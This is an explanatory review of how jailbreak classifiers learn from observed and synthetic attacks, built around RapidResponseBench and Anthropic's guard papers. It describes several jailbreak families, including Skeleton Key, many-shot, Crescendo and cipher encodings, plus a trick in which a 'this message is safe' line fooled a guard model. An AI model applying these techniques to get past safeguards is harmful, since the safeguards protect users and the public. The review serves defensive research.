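# How fast jailbreak classifiers improve with the number of attacks they have seen

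## What a jailbreak classifier learns from and what its learning curve shows

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that tries to make a language model give help its developer trained it to refuse. Refusal training stops only some of these attempts, so many developers also run a second model, called a jailbreak classifier or guard, which labels a prompt or exchange as an attack or as benign and blocks the attacks. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that the company's first generation of guards cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

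An input guard reads the prompt before the model does, and an output guard reads the answer as the model writes it. Each misses attacks that make sense only when the prompt and answer are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer on its own looked like cooking. To address this, the researchers built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. To save computation, they also built a cascade, in which a lightweight guard screens all traffic and passes the suspicious part (about a tenth, in one version) to a larger and more accurate one.

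Guards are usually far smaller than the models they protect, and a developer can retrain one in hours without changing the main model. This makes it practical to keep training a guard after release.

### The update cycle

A jailbreak classifier starts learning after an attack gets past the guard, the model answers, and the developer later finds out. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes this order of events in its benchmark, RapidResponseBench, where a slow check can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it.

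Developers find these failures in several ways. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists contractors who watch public forums and black markets, a bug bounty that pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a jailbreak that works across a whole domain of dangerous questions, and offline monitors, which are classifiers run on past conversations. These monitors can be slower and more accurate than the live guard because no user is waiting for them.

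An observed example is a real, successful jailbreak that the developer has found and may train on. Because one example is very little to train on, the developer uses a language model to generate more, a step called proliferation. The model summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes new attacks that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. The developer then retrains the guard on a mixture of these synthetic attacks and benign prompts, checks it and redeploys it.

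Retraining itself takes only 30 to 40 minutes, according to Anthropic, but evaluation adds one to two hours, and the new guard sometimes takes days to reach production. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, by Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese security company Sangfor, reports that going from a confirmed failure to an updated guard takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process this replaced took 40 to 90 hours.

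In a public case of the cycle in June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity guards, into identifying software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained an improved classifier on the reported behaviour, and the classifier now blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which matters when interpreting the 99% figure.

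In each round of this cycle, at least one attack succeeds. A learning curve plots the guard's remaining error against the experience it has trained on. From the curve's shape, a defender can estimate how many attacks will succeed before the guard blocks a family of similar ones. If the error falls close to zero after one observed example, a new kind of attack succeeds once, plus however many times it gets through during retraining. If the error declines slowly, many more attacks succeed. For some idealised learners, theorists have proved upper limits on the total, called mistake bounds.

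### Families, variants and held-out families

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has forbidden its model to give out baking recipes. A user asks for a lemon cake recipe but shifts every letter of the request three places along the alphabet, so that "lemon cake" becomes "ohprq fdnh", and tells the model to decode the text and answer it. The guard doesn't flag the encoded text, and the model gives the recipe. The developer later finds this conversation and retrains the guard on it.

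Testing the new guard on the same prompt would only show that it can memorise. There are three more informative tests.

- The user applies the same three-letter shift to a different request, "dssoh slh" for apple pie. This is an in-distribution attack: a new attack made by the same procedure as the observed example.
- The user writes the lemon cake request in Morse code. This is a variant, an attack from an observed family altered in a way that the defender has not seen.
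- The user drops ciphers and asks the model to play a grandmother reading her recipe cards aloud. If the training data contain no role-play attacks, role-play is a held-out family.

An attack family is a set of jailbreaks that share a strategy, such as hiding the request in a code. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a jailbreak into an exploit, the reusable part that gets the model to comply, and a payload, the harmful request attached to it. An in-distribution attack keeps the exploit and changes the payload. A variant modifies the exploit, and an attack from a held-out family uses a different one.

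Experimenters decide where one attack family ends and the next begins. Peng and colleagues train on letter-shift ciphers and ASCII codes and treat Morse code as an unseen variant of the same family. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses three much broader categories: obfuscation (which includes Base64, another way to encode text), code-based attacks (which bury the request in a program) and templates (which wrap it in innocent-looking instructions). Training a guard on "three families" may therefore mean training it on three ciphers or on nearly every type of attack in circulation, depending on how the experimenter defines a family.

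### What counts as a success

The usual measure of error is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that pass the guard and get a harmful answer from the model. If the guard misses 10 of 100 attacks and the model refuses 6 of those 10, the ASR is 4%, although the guard's miss rate is 10%. Piet and colleagues report the miss rate (the false negative rate), and Yang and colleagues report the share of jailbreaks detected, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Neither result can be plotted directly as an ASR.

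An attack's measured success rate also depends on how its answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three open-weight models and scored the results with three different judges. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked that the answer contained no refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the apparent successes were only the request translated back into English.

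The number of attempts per request can also change the shape of a learning curve. Many benchmarks count a harmful request as a success if any of K attempts gets through. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

The same formula shows how the number of attempts can distort a guard's learning curve. If one round of retraining cuts the per-attempt success rate from 10% to 1% and a second cuts it to 0.1%, each round is a tenfold improvement per attempt. But the chance of success within 90 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 60% and then to about 9%, which makes the second round look more effective than the first. The formula is only a sketch, since real attackers adapt between attempts and real requests differ in difficulty, but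 the distortion is reason enough to ask how many attempts each point on a curve allows.

### Why the false positive rate has to stay fixed

A guard typically gives each prompt a score and blocks those that score at or above a decision threshold the developer chooses. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the guard blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false positive rate, without any learning.

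The table uses invented numbers: 10,000 benign prompts, 1,000 attacks, and a model that answers every attack the guard lets through.

| Guard | Threshold | Benign prompts blocked | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guard | 0.9 | 10 (0.1%) | 100 (10%) |
| Old guard | 0.5 | 200 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Retrained guard | 0.5 | 200 (2%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Retrained guard | 0.8 | 10 (0.1%) | 40 (4%) |

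Lowering the old guard's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts ASR fivefold without any retraining. A developer who retrains the guard and lowers the threshold at the same time could report a twentyfold improvement, from 10% to 0.5%. At the original false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained guard lets through 4% of attacks, so retraining alone cuts ASR by a factor of 2.5.

This happens with real detectors too. The baseline detector that Piet and colleagues tested missed 4% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 2% at a false positive rate of 1%. The version retrained weekly missed 0.3% and 0.2% at the same settings. At either setting, the baseline missed at least ten times as many jailbreaks as the retrained detector. Comparing the baseline at the strict setting with the retrained detector at the loose one would exaggerate the improvement to twenty times.

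Keeping the threshold at the same number does not solve the problem, because the scores can move. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze a guard that reads a language model's internal activations, along with its threshold, and then updated the language model. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the guard's ability to rank attacks above benign prompts barely changed. The standard measure of this ability, the chance that a random attack outscores a random benign prompt, moved by at most 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. Retraining a guard can also shift its scores, so the threshold needs to be reset each time. Resetting it requires benign prompts but no new attacks. Peng and colleagues reset the threshold of their fine-tuned guard in this way, and Cunningham and colleagues set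 theirs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, before comparing an exchange classifier with the older design.

Published results do not always include this control. In one trial, Anthropic trained a guard on proliferated versions of older attacks and tested it on later ones. ASR fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false positives on a set of very hard biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Some of the fall in ASR may have come from the guard becoming stricter about biology in general, but we can't tell how much from these figures. The repair after the Amazon report is hard to judge for the same reason, because Anthropic gave the 99% blocking rate without saying how many more harmless requests were caught. False-positive rates also depend on the benign test set. The same guard could easily have a rate of 20% on graduate-level biology and 0.1% on everyday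 chat.

A classifier can also block fewer harmless requests at the expense of letting more attacks through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. We would need the attack success rate before and after retraining to know whether the classifier became more accurate or only more lenient.

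### Four different horizontal axes

"More experience" can mean at least four things. In terms of the recipe example, they are:

- observed examples per family: how many successful letter-shift attacks the developer has found;
- synthetic attacks per family: how many imitations of them a language model has written for training;
- families seen: whether the training data hold only ciphers, or role-play and code tricks too;
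- update steps or time: how often the developer has retrained the guard, or how many weeks have passed.

One round at Sangfor increases all four counts at once. Sangfor starts with at least 30 examples of one new threat, generates about 4,000 synthetic samples from them (half of them benign), and updates the guard once. If ASR halved in such a round, the result could be described as a halving per family, per 30 examples or per 2,000 synthetic attacks, and each description would imply a different result for a developer with one example and plenty of computing power. Sangfor's count of threats also combines two kinds, since three of the six in the study were new jailbreak techniques and three were new harmful topics asked about in plain language. The 30 examples need not all be successful attacks on the live guard, because the staff also gather techniques from preprints and security forums.

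The same entanglement affects curves that look cleaner, such as the one in RapidResponseBench, where the point labelled "one observed example" already stands for up to 1,000 synthetic attacks. The number of synthetic attacks per strategy stays the same as the number of observed examples grows, so observing more examples adds variety to the originals being imitated but hardly increases the total number of attacks.

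Yang and colleagues found that their guard needed a median of two update steps, with a range of 2 to 38, to reach its best detection rate on a new attack. This count measures how soon the learning curve flattens, but not how high the attack success rate remains afterward. A guard that levels off early at a poor detection rate would therefore score well.

Learning curves plotted over calendar time are the hardest to interpret, because the attacks change along with the classifier. Piet and colleagues trained a classifier on the first month of their data and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, only because people had moved on to other jailbreaks. A flat line over time can therefore mean that the classifier learned nothing and the attacks stayed the same, or that it learned as fast as the attacks changed. On a curve plotted against the number of examples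 seen, with the same test attacks at every point, a flat line can only mean that the extra examples did not help.

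## Measuring the effect of more observed attacks from the same families

In November 2024, Peng and colleagues used RapidResponseBench to plot attack success against the number of observed examples, with the same test attacks at every point. After one observed example from each attack family, their best method cut the success rate of in-distribution attacks by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) and that of variants by 93.6% (more than 15-fold).

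The numbers come from 2024 models behind a small input guard, and a current system would have a different baseline. The procedure is less dated, and later researchers still use its attacks and training method. The gap between the two figures deserves more attention than either figure alone. After retraining, variants succeeded at 6.4% of their original rate and in-distribution attacks at 0.4% of theirs, a difference of about sixteen times.

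### Six attack families and their variants

The researchers built their attacks with EasyJailbreak, a toolkit that automates published jailbreaks. They chose six methods, treated each as a family, and wrote an altered version of each to represent an attacker who adapts.

| Family | Observed and in-distribution attacks | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request until the target complies | Also translates words, inserts random characters and misspells sensitive words |
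| ReNeLLM | Garbles the request and hides it in a LaTeX table or Python script for the model to complete | Hides the request in a paragraph for the model to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to answer everything and to put a warning before harmful content | Also tells the model to open with words of agreement |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples ("shots") of a model complying with harmful requests | Uses more shots |
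| Crescendo | Leads a conversation towards the harmful request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages in Base64 or leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits |
| Cipher | Encodes the request with a letter shift or as ASCII codes | Encodes the request in Morse code |

The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a public list. The researchers drew 100 at random for the attacks that the defender may observe, and another 100 each for the in-distribution test and the variants. No request appears in more than one set, so a guard can't do well by remembering the topics it trained on.

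These variants differ greatly in how much they change the original attack. Morse code replaces every character of a letter-shift attack, while the Skeleton Key variant only adds one instruction to the prompt. The many-shot variant may give the guard almost the same input as the original, because the guard accepts at most 8,192 tokens (word fragments) and the benchmark's software cuts the middle out of anything longer. If a many-shot prompt already exceeds that limit, the software removes any further shots.

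Many-shot attacks also had to be modified for the benchmark, because the guard blocked the plain version every time. Peng and colleagues added a line to each user message saying that the message was safe. This worked because the guard is itself a language model and tends to follow instructions. They say the change doesn't affect their core findings, but it puts the same odd sentence into every attack in the family, which probably makes this family unusually easy to learn from one example.

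The 93.6% reduction is an average across six attack families. If all six had started with equal success rates, the same average could come from five families falling to zero and the sixth keeping 38% of its original successes. The researchers plot each family separately in an appendix, but their text and headline numbers use the averages.

### The guarded models and the judge

Peng and colleagues tested three target models: GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They placed Llama-Guard-2-8B, an open guard model from Meta, in front of each as an input guard, which lets the target model stream its answer without waiting for a second check. They excluded many-shot attacks on GPT-4o because these never succeeded, leaving 17 combinations of target model and attack family.

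A larger model, Llama-3-Instruct-70B, judges from the answers which attacks succeeded and serves as the slow after-the-fact check. Nguyen and colleagues found that measured success rates can depend heavily on the judge, so RapidResponseBench's results may depend on this choice of model.

The ratios probably don't depend much on the choice of judge. Retraining the guard changes how many attacks reach the target model, and the judge scores only the answers to those attacks. A more lenient judge would raise the ASR before and after retraining by about the same multiple, so a 240-fold reduction would stay near 240-fold. This would not hold if the attacks that still pass differ from the ones that used to. For example, badly garbled prompts might slip past the guard but also confuse the target model, and a lenient judge would count the useless answers as successes.

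To measure how each defence affects ordinary users, the researchers ran it on WildChat conversations already filtered for inappropriate content and counted refusals. The refusal rate is for the whole system, so it includes requests that the target model refuses on its own.

They reset the fine-tuned guard's threshold on the training set to keep this rate constant. A fine-tuned guard usually gives lower attack scores to benign prompts it has trained on than to new ones, so a threshold that preserves the refusal rate on the training prompts will tend to block a few more of the new ones. That may be why the guard's refusal rate still rose slightly in the test.

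### How each of the five methods learns

All five methods receive the same observed attacks, synthetic attacks and benign prompts from WildChat. To produce the synthetic attacks, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct tries 1,000 times per family to imitate the observed examples, with the attempts spread evenly over different harmful requests.

Guard fine-tuning changes the guard's own parameters. The training set holds about 6,000 attacks (5,000 for GPT-4o, which has one family fewer) and an equal number of benign prompts. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They made one pass through the data in batches of 32, or about 375 updates.

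In the regex method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes a regular expression for each known attack, which is a text-matching pattern such as "four consonants in a row". A program checks that the pattern matches the attack and none of a fixed set of benign prompts. If the check fails, the program returns the failure to Claude, for up to five tries. The filter blocks a prompt if any of the collected patterns matches it.

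The cake example from the previous section shows how narrow such rules can be. The pattern for four consonants in a row matches "ohprq fdnh", the shifted form of "lemon cake", but misses "dssoh slh", which is "apple pie" in the same cipher, because its longest runs have only three consonants. Shortening the pattern to three catches both requests but also blocks any request that mentions strawberries. Neither pattern detects Morse code. Real prompts are longer and give Claude more information, but the difficulty is the same.

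The embedding method uses a small model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers x, called an embedding, such that prompts with similar content get similar lists. It then fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an attack as

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b. To discourage false alarms, the researchers counted each benign prompt five times as much as each attack. The classifier can only separate attacks from benign prompts with one flat boundary in the embedding space, so it depends heavily on whether the embedding model puts a new attack near the old ones.

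The few-shot guard does not update any weights. For each incoming prompt, a program finds the five most similar observed attacks and gives them to the guard as examples. The number of examples stays at five, but they are more likely to include a close match when more attacks have been observed.

The last method, which Peng and colleagues call Defense Prompt, adds a short reminder of the target model's principles to the end of the user's prompt instead of blocking anything. Claude writes one of these suffixes for each known attack, and may not simply order a refusal. It revises the suffix for up to five rounds, until the attack fails and a comparable benign request still gets an answer. For each new prompt, the system picks a suffix by similarity. Success depends on what the target model writes, so the choice of judge matters much more for this method than for a guard.

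### Results after one example

Guard fine-tuning and regex improved fastest. With one example per family, each cut the success rate of in-distribution attacks more than 15-fold, and fine-tuning cut it by far more. The other three methods needed more examples to achieve similar reductions.

The two leading methods no longer performed similarly on variants. Regex and the embedding classifier got much worse, while fine-tuning and the few-shot guard lost less. This fits how the methods work. A rule that matches a Python script with a suspicious comment will miss the same request in an ordinary paragraph. A fine-tuned guard starts with a good deal of knowledge about language and harmful requests, so it can learn patterns that are less tied to the exact wording.

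Defense Prompt sometimes did better on variants than on in-distribution attacks, possibly because altering an attack can weaken it. A target model that already struggles with a heavily encoded conversation might need only a small reminder to refuse.

The paper states the main results as reductions, which can make the leftover risk hard to picture. A rough absolute scale follows from another of its figures: with one example per family, the fine-tuned guard's ASR averaged about 1.3% over the two test sets combined. Suppose both sets started from the same ASR, A, and count equally. Then

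(0.004A + 0.064A) / 2 = 1.3%, so A ≈ 38%.

On these assumptions, retraining cut ASR from 38% to about 0.15% on in-distribution attacks and to about 2.4% on variants. An attacker who only swaps in a new request would succeed about once in 650 tries, and one who uses the altered version would succeed about once in 41. The true starting rates surely differed between the sets, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The in-distribution figure is also imprecise because 0.15% of 1,700 test attacks is only two or three successes.

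*do not write jailbreak papers*, an opinion piece in ICLR Blogposts, treats it as already known that patches leave the underlying vulnerability in place, and places little value on showing that a small change to a patched attack breaks the new safeguard. That view fits the regex results fairly well but the fine-tuning results less well, because a more than 15-fold reduction on attacks the guard never trained on is much more than a patch for one prompt.

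However, the researchers fixed the variants in advance, so nobody probed the retrained guard, found what it still missed and tried again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design attacks to evade it, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well those would work.

### From one example to twenty-five

ASR fell further on both test sets for most methods as the number of observed examples increased. The benchmark's text gives exact reductions only for the first example, and the remaining results appear only in plots. In those plots, fine-tuning remains the best method for a given number of examples.

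With fine-tuning, the first example removes 99.6% of the in-distribution successes, so the next two dozen can remove at most the remaining 0.4%. A defender can conclude that one example was nearly enough, but the shape of the curve is hard to determine because nearly the whole fall happens before the first measured point. The effect of later examples is easier to see on the variant curve, where 6.4% of the original successes remain after the first example, and easier still with the slower methods.

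Refusal rates complicate the comparison. Every method refused more WildChat prompts than the original system did, by margins the researchers consider acceptable, and the effect of more examples on the refusal rate varied by method. Only fine-tuning had its threshold reset, so when another method's ASR falls as examples accumulate, part of the fall may come from blocking more prompts of every kind. Regex is especially prone to this because it blocks any prompt that matches a pattern on its list, so adding patterns can increase false alarms but never reduce them.

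Fine-tuning increased refusals the least, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence that the guard had become better at telling attacks from benign prompts rather than just stricter. They also plot its ASR against refusal rate at 1, 5 and 25 examples per family, so readers can compare the three guards at the same refusal rate.

They note that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, while the fine-tuned version had. Some of the fine-tuned version's advantage may therefore come from having learned what WildChat conversations look like, which would help less on a service with different users.

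### What changes along the horizontal axis

Because the number of synthetic attempts per family is fixed, each observed example gets fewer imitations as the defender finds more. If the attempts divide evenly, the training data change like this:

| Observed examples per family | Imitations of each example | Synthetic attempts per family | Training updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 375 |
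| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | about 375 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | about 375 |

Only the variety of the original attacks grows from row to row, so the curve can't be used to predict the result for a developer who finds an attack but can't imitate it. With one example per family, the fine-tuned guard had an average ASR of 12% without synthetic attacks and 1.3% with them.

More varied originals probably help mostly by covering more of the types of attack in a family. The cipher family contains two encodings and the ReNeLLM family two kinds of document, so a single example can show only one type. If both types are equally common, the chance that n examples include both is 1 − 2 × (1/2)^n, which is zero for one example, 94% for five and practically 100% for 25. By this estimate, most of the benefit of extra examples should come by the fifth, at least in families with two main types.

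The in-distribution test is also a little harder at the first point than its name suggests, because a guard that had trained on one letter-shift attack faced ASCII attacks as well. Since in-distribution ASR still fell by 99.6%, the guard must have blocked most of the ASCII attacks, unless cipher attacks rarely worked on these models to begin with.

The researchers also assumed that a defender can't sort attacks into families. They gave the language model one observed example at a time to imitate, even when they had 25 from the same family, so it couldn't compare several attacks and work out what they had in common. A developer who did sort them could supply five letter-shift prompts together, and might get more from each extra example than this curve shows.

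The improvement from zero examples to one is the hardest to interpret, because it includes whatever a guard gains from any fine-tuning on jailbreaks. The guard with zero examples is Llama Guard 2 as Meta released it, while the guard with one example has gone through hundreds of updates on thousands of attacks and thousands of WildChat prompts. RapidResponseBench doesn't compare the retrained guard with one fine-tuned on equally many synthetic attacks of unrelated kinds, which would isolate the value of the observed example. General fine-tuning on jailbreaks seems unlikely to account for most of the 240-fold reduction, but it could account for a fair share of the smaller reduction on variants.

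### Later work with the same attacks

In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM attacks from RapidResponseBench without a separate guard. Their system keeps a library of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When a user sends a prompt, the system finds the most similar entries and places them before the prompt as examples for the target model. The library starts with 50,000 plain harmful requests, and the developer adds attacks from a new family as they appear.

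One of their experiments comes close to a learning curve over the number of observed attacks. They varied how many attacks from a new family they added and checked whether the search found them among tens of thousands of other entries. For both Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, adding 8 to 16 attacks was enough for nearly all the retrieved entries to belong to the right family.

Another experiment varied how many retrieved examples the target model received. The figures are averages over the two families and three small open models.

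| Examples placed before the prompt | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.9% |
| 2 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 17.6% |
| 4 | 16.2% |

Again, most of the fall in ASR comes at the start. The later steps are too small to rely on, and individual results go up as well as down. With Skeleton Key against the Qwen model, ASR was 34.7% with two examples, 43.9% with three and 32.6% with four. The horizontal axis also differs from the one in RapidResponseBench. It shows the number of attacks placed before the prompt, while the library held 100 attacks from each family throughout.

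Four examples reduced the attack success rate about 3.5-fold, far less than fine-tuning did in the original benchmark. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues used neither a guard nor synthetic imitations, and they didn't run the fine-tuned guard on their own models. They object to fine-tuning because repeating it for each new attack is expensive and can make a model forget what it learned earlier.

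The complaint about cost is stronger against retraining the main model than against retraining an 8-billion-parameter guard. But the benchmark does fail to test forgetting, because it trains each guard once, on all the families together, so there is no earlier update to forget. Yang et al. and Ming et al. instead updated their guards repeatedly as new attacks came in.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the fine-tuning pipeline with the newer Llama Guard 4 and three of the six families. Its uncompromised guard blocked 0.8% to 3.2% of benign prompts. The study used 300 observed examples per family from the outset, so it does not show how the results change with the number of examples.

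### Whether one family's examples help with another's variants

With one example per family, the guard trains on all six examples before it receives any variant. Some variants use alterations from another family's ordinary attacks.

The clearest overlap is between PAIR and ReNeLLM. The PAIR variant translates words, inserts random characters and misspells sensitive terms. Standard ReNeLLM does all three, so a guard trained on it could have learned to recognise requests altered in these ways, including those from PAIR. Crescendo and the cipher family also overlap. The Crescendo variant encodes the user's messages, and although the cipher attacks in the training data use other encodings, training on them could still make a guard more likely to flag encoded text.

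This is an inference from the descriptions of the attacks. Peng and colleagues didn't train a guard on one family at a time, so their results can't show how much of the 93.6% came from transfer between families.

Chen and colleagues ran one small test of whether examples from one attack family help defend against another. They gave their target models ReNeLLM examples and then attacked them with Skeleton Key. ASR was 53.4% with no defence, 40.6% with ordinary examples of refusing harmful requests, and 42.5% with the ReNeLLM examples, so the attack-specific examples were no better than generic ones. But the two attacks have almost nothing in common, since ReNeLLM disguises the request and Skeleton Key openly asks the model to change its rules. The pairs of families that overlap would be a better test.

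Another experiment suggests that protection against unfamiliar attacks depends on which attack methods are combined in training. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes a defence trained on two or three of five attack methods and then tested on different ones. Training on ReNeLLM together with CodeAttack, which hides requests in program code, worked especially well against unfamiliar attacks. Training on PAIR together with FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of the text, helped less. The result makes it plausible that training on one family also helped the guard in RapidResponseBench detect others, but it doesn't show how much, because this defence isn't a fine-tuned guard like that one.

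The size of this effect matters to developers because they won't necessarily observe all six attacks at once. A developer who has found a PAIR attack but never seen ReNeLLM might block noticeably fewer misspelled PAIR attacks than the published average implies. A direct test would be to fine-tune one guard on PAIR alone and another on PAIR and ReNeLLM, with the same number of synthetic attacks and the same refusal rate, and compare the two on the misspelled PAIR attacks. This would take few resources by the field's standards.

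## Adding synthetic variations of each observed attack

When a developer has found only one example of an attack family, the guard in RapidResponseBench learns almost entirely from synthetic variations of it. The developer can generate more variations without waiting for more real attacks, so it matters how many can be added before the attack success rate (ASR) stops falling.

### How a language model imitates a jailbreak

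Peng and colleagues generate each imitation from one observed jailbreak and one new harmful request. A program gives both to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which briefly summarises the jailbreak's strategy and then writes an attack that applies the same strategy and structure to the new request. Because the model's safety training might make it refuse, the researchers write the first words of its reply and it continues from there. The program then extracts the finished attack. If the observed jailbreak is a conversation, the model writes a whole conversation too. The program cuts turns from the beginning of any example that is too long for the model to read.

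For the encoded lemon cake request from the first section, the summary might be "shift each letter three places and ask for an answer to the decoded text", and the new attack might ask for apple pie in the same cipher. The model can lose the strategy, for instance by shifting the letters so inconsistently that nobody could decode the result. It can also keep the cipher but replace the forbidden request with an allowed one, such as asking who invented apple pie.

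In both of the failed outputs that Peng and colleagues print, the model followed the attack strategy but changed the request. In one, it wrote its text as ASCII codes, as intended, but the decoded text is a muddled question about secure access to a network instead of a request for help breaking into one. In the other, it reproduced the Skeleton Key framing, but instead of making the assigned request for a bomb, it asked how to build a household device that warns the neighbours of an emergency. Even one of the outputs listed as faithful changed the topic, from identity theft in the assigned request to self-harm in the resulting Python script.

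The researchers say there are many such failures but give no rate. Most of the failures probably went into the training data anyway, because six families with 1,000 attempts each give 6,000 attacks, and the training set held about 6,000.

If a harmless request is written in the form of an attack and labelled as one, the guard learns to block that form whatever the content. This probably does little harm in the benchmark and may even help, since few ordinary chatbot users write in ASCII codes. On a puzzle website, though, the same guard would block harmless requests written in code. Ming and colleagues address this by also rewriting safe requests in the new form and labelling them benign.

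In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper on Anthropic's first generation of guards, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that low-quality synthetic attacks can make a classifier worse. They recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from a model without refusal training. The team trained an early prototype partly on attacks from an automated red-teaming system, which prompts a model to invent jailbreaks, and found that these attacks helped. But they excluded the system's output from a later version's training data because its supposedly benign examples were too close to the forbidden topics and added noise.

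### From no imitations to 1,000

Peng and colleagues gave each defence one observed example per family and varied the number of synthetic attempts from 0 to 1,000. They averaged ASR over in-distribution attacks and variants. The fine-tuned guard's ASR fell ninefold, from 12% to about 1.3%. ASR roughly halved for regex and the embedding classifier. It barely improved for Defense Prompt, which appends a reminder to the user's prompt.

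With no imitations, Defense Prompt did better than both fine-tuning and regex. A developer who can't generate imitations would therefore rank the defences differently from one who can generate a thousand.

A guard trained on 1,000 synthetic attacks per family would normally get far more training than one that had only the observed example. To keep the amount of training about equal, the researchers repeated the available synthetic attacks until each dataset was as large as in the full condition. When there were no synthetic attacks, they repeated the single observed jailbreak. Every guard went through about the same number of updates, with the same balance of attacks and benign prompts, so the fall from 12% to 1.3% comes from having different attacks to learn from rather than from longer training.

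The comparison with the control may slightly overstate the benefit of the imitations. Training on the same prompt about a thousand times could lead the guard to memorise it, and a developer with only one example would probably stop much earlier. Nobody has reported how a guard would do after a shorter, better-tuned training run on the bare examples. If it reached 8%, for example, the imitations would account for a sixfold reduction instead of a ninefold one.

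The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of new requests and new wording, because each imitation changes both. A developer could vary the request without a language model by pasting other harmful requests into the observed jailbreak. For a cipher, a short program could encode any number of requests without errors. Peng and colleagues didn't compare these simple substitutions with full imitations, so their results don't show whether the model's rewording helps.

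The combined average also doesn't show how much of the improvement was on in-distribution attacks and how much was on variants. That would take separate figures for the two test sets. The previous section estimated the final ASR at about 0.15% on in-distribution attacks and 2.4% on variants. Without imitations, the guard's average ASR was 12%. If, as seems likely, it did at least as badly on variants as on in-distribution attacks, its ASR on variants was at least 12%, and imitations cut that at least fivefold. But the same average could also come from about 22% on in-distribution attacks and 2.4% on variants, in which case imitations didn't help on variants.

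### Larger models as imitators

The researchers also varied the model that writes the imitations, using models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The fine-tuned guard's ASR was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though some stronger models gave worse results than weaker ones. The other defences hardly benefited from stronger models.

Peng and colleagues call this gain "modest" in their introduction but later say that the guard "benefits substantially". It looks modest compared with the gain in the volume experiment. Using a model 50 times the size gave a 40% cut, a factor of about 1.7, while going from no imitations to 1,000 gave a factor of nine.

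Some of the unevenness may be noise. Each of the two test sets has 100 attacks for each of the 17 combinations of target model and attack family, so an ASR of 1.3% means about 44 successes out of 3,400. Chance alone would move that count by six or seven in either direction. The researchers suggest other explanations. A more capable model may refuse more often to write attacks, produce less varied ones, or write less like the model that generated the test attacks.

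That last possibility also affects how to interpret the volume experiment. A language model wrote nearly all the attacks in the training data, while people wrote the benign prompts, so a guard could lower its training error partly by learning to recognise machine-written text. A language model also wrote some of the test attacks, such as those from PAIR and Crescendo, so recognising machine-written text would look like skill at detecting jailbreaks. It would help less against attacks written by people.

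### Synthetic data that does not start from an observed attack

Anthropic's classifiers show how detection changes with much more synthetic data. Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution, a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content, instead of starting from observed jailbreaks. They had a model without refusal training write requests and answers for each category, then altered these with transformations such as translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.

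The plots show the share of attacks detected, at a fixed limit on false positives, against the amount of training data and against the number of transformations. The test attacks combined jailbreak techniques with text transformations such as ciphers. Of these, 5,681 used only techniques and transformations absent from the training data, and some were designed specifically to get past guards.

Detection improved substantially with more training data and, generally, with more transformations. The transformation result is more useful to a developer deciding what to generate. Sharma and colleagues tested transformations on a quarter of the training data, so the dataset became more varied without getting larger. Variety also helped at constant volume in RapidResponseBench's similar repetition control.

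The test of data volume has no such control, and guards given more data probably also trained for longer. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) points out the same problem in its scaling experiment. The experiment trained defences for a small language model on between 100 and about 63,000 examples from a safety dataset. The training schedule stayed fixed as the data grew, so larger sets generally meant more updates and computation.

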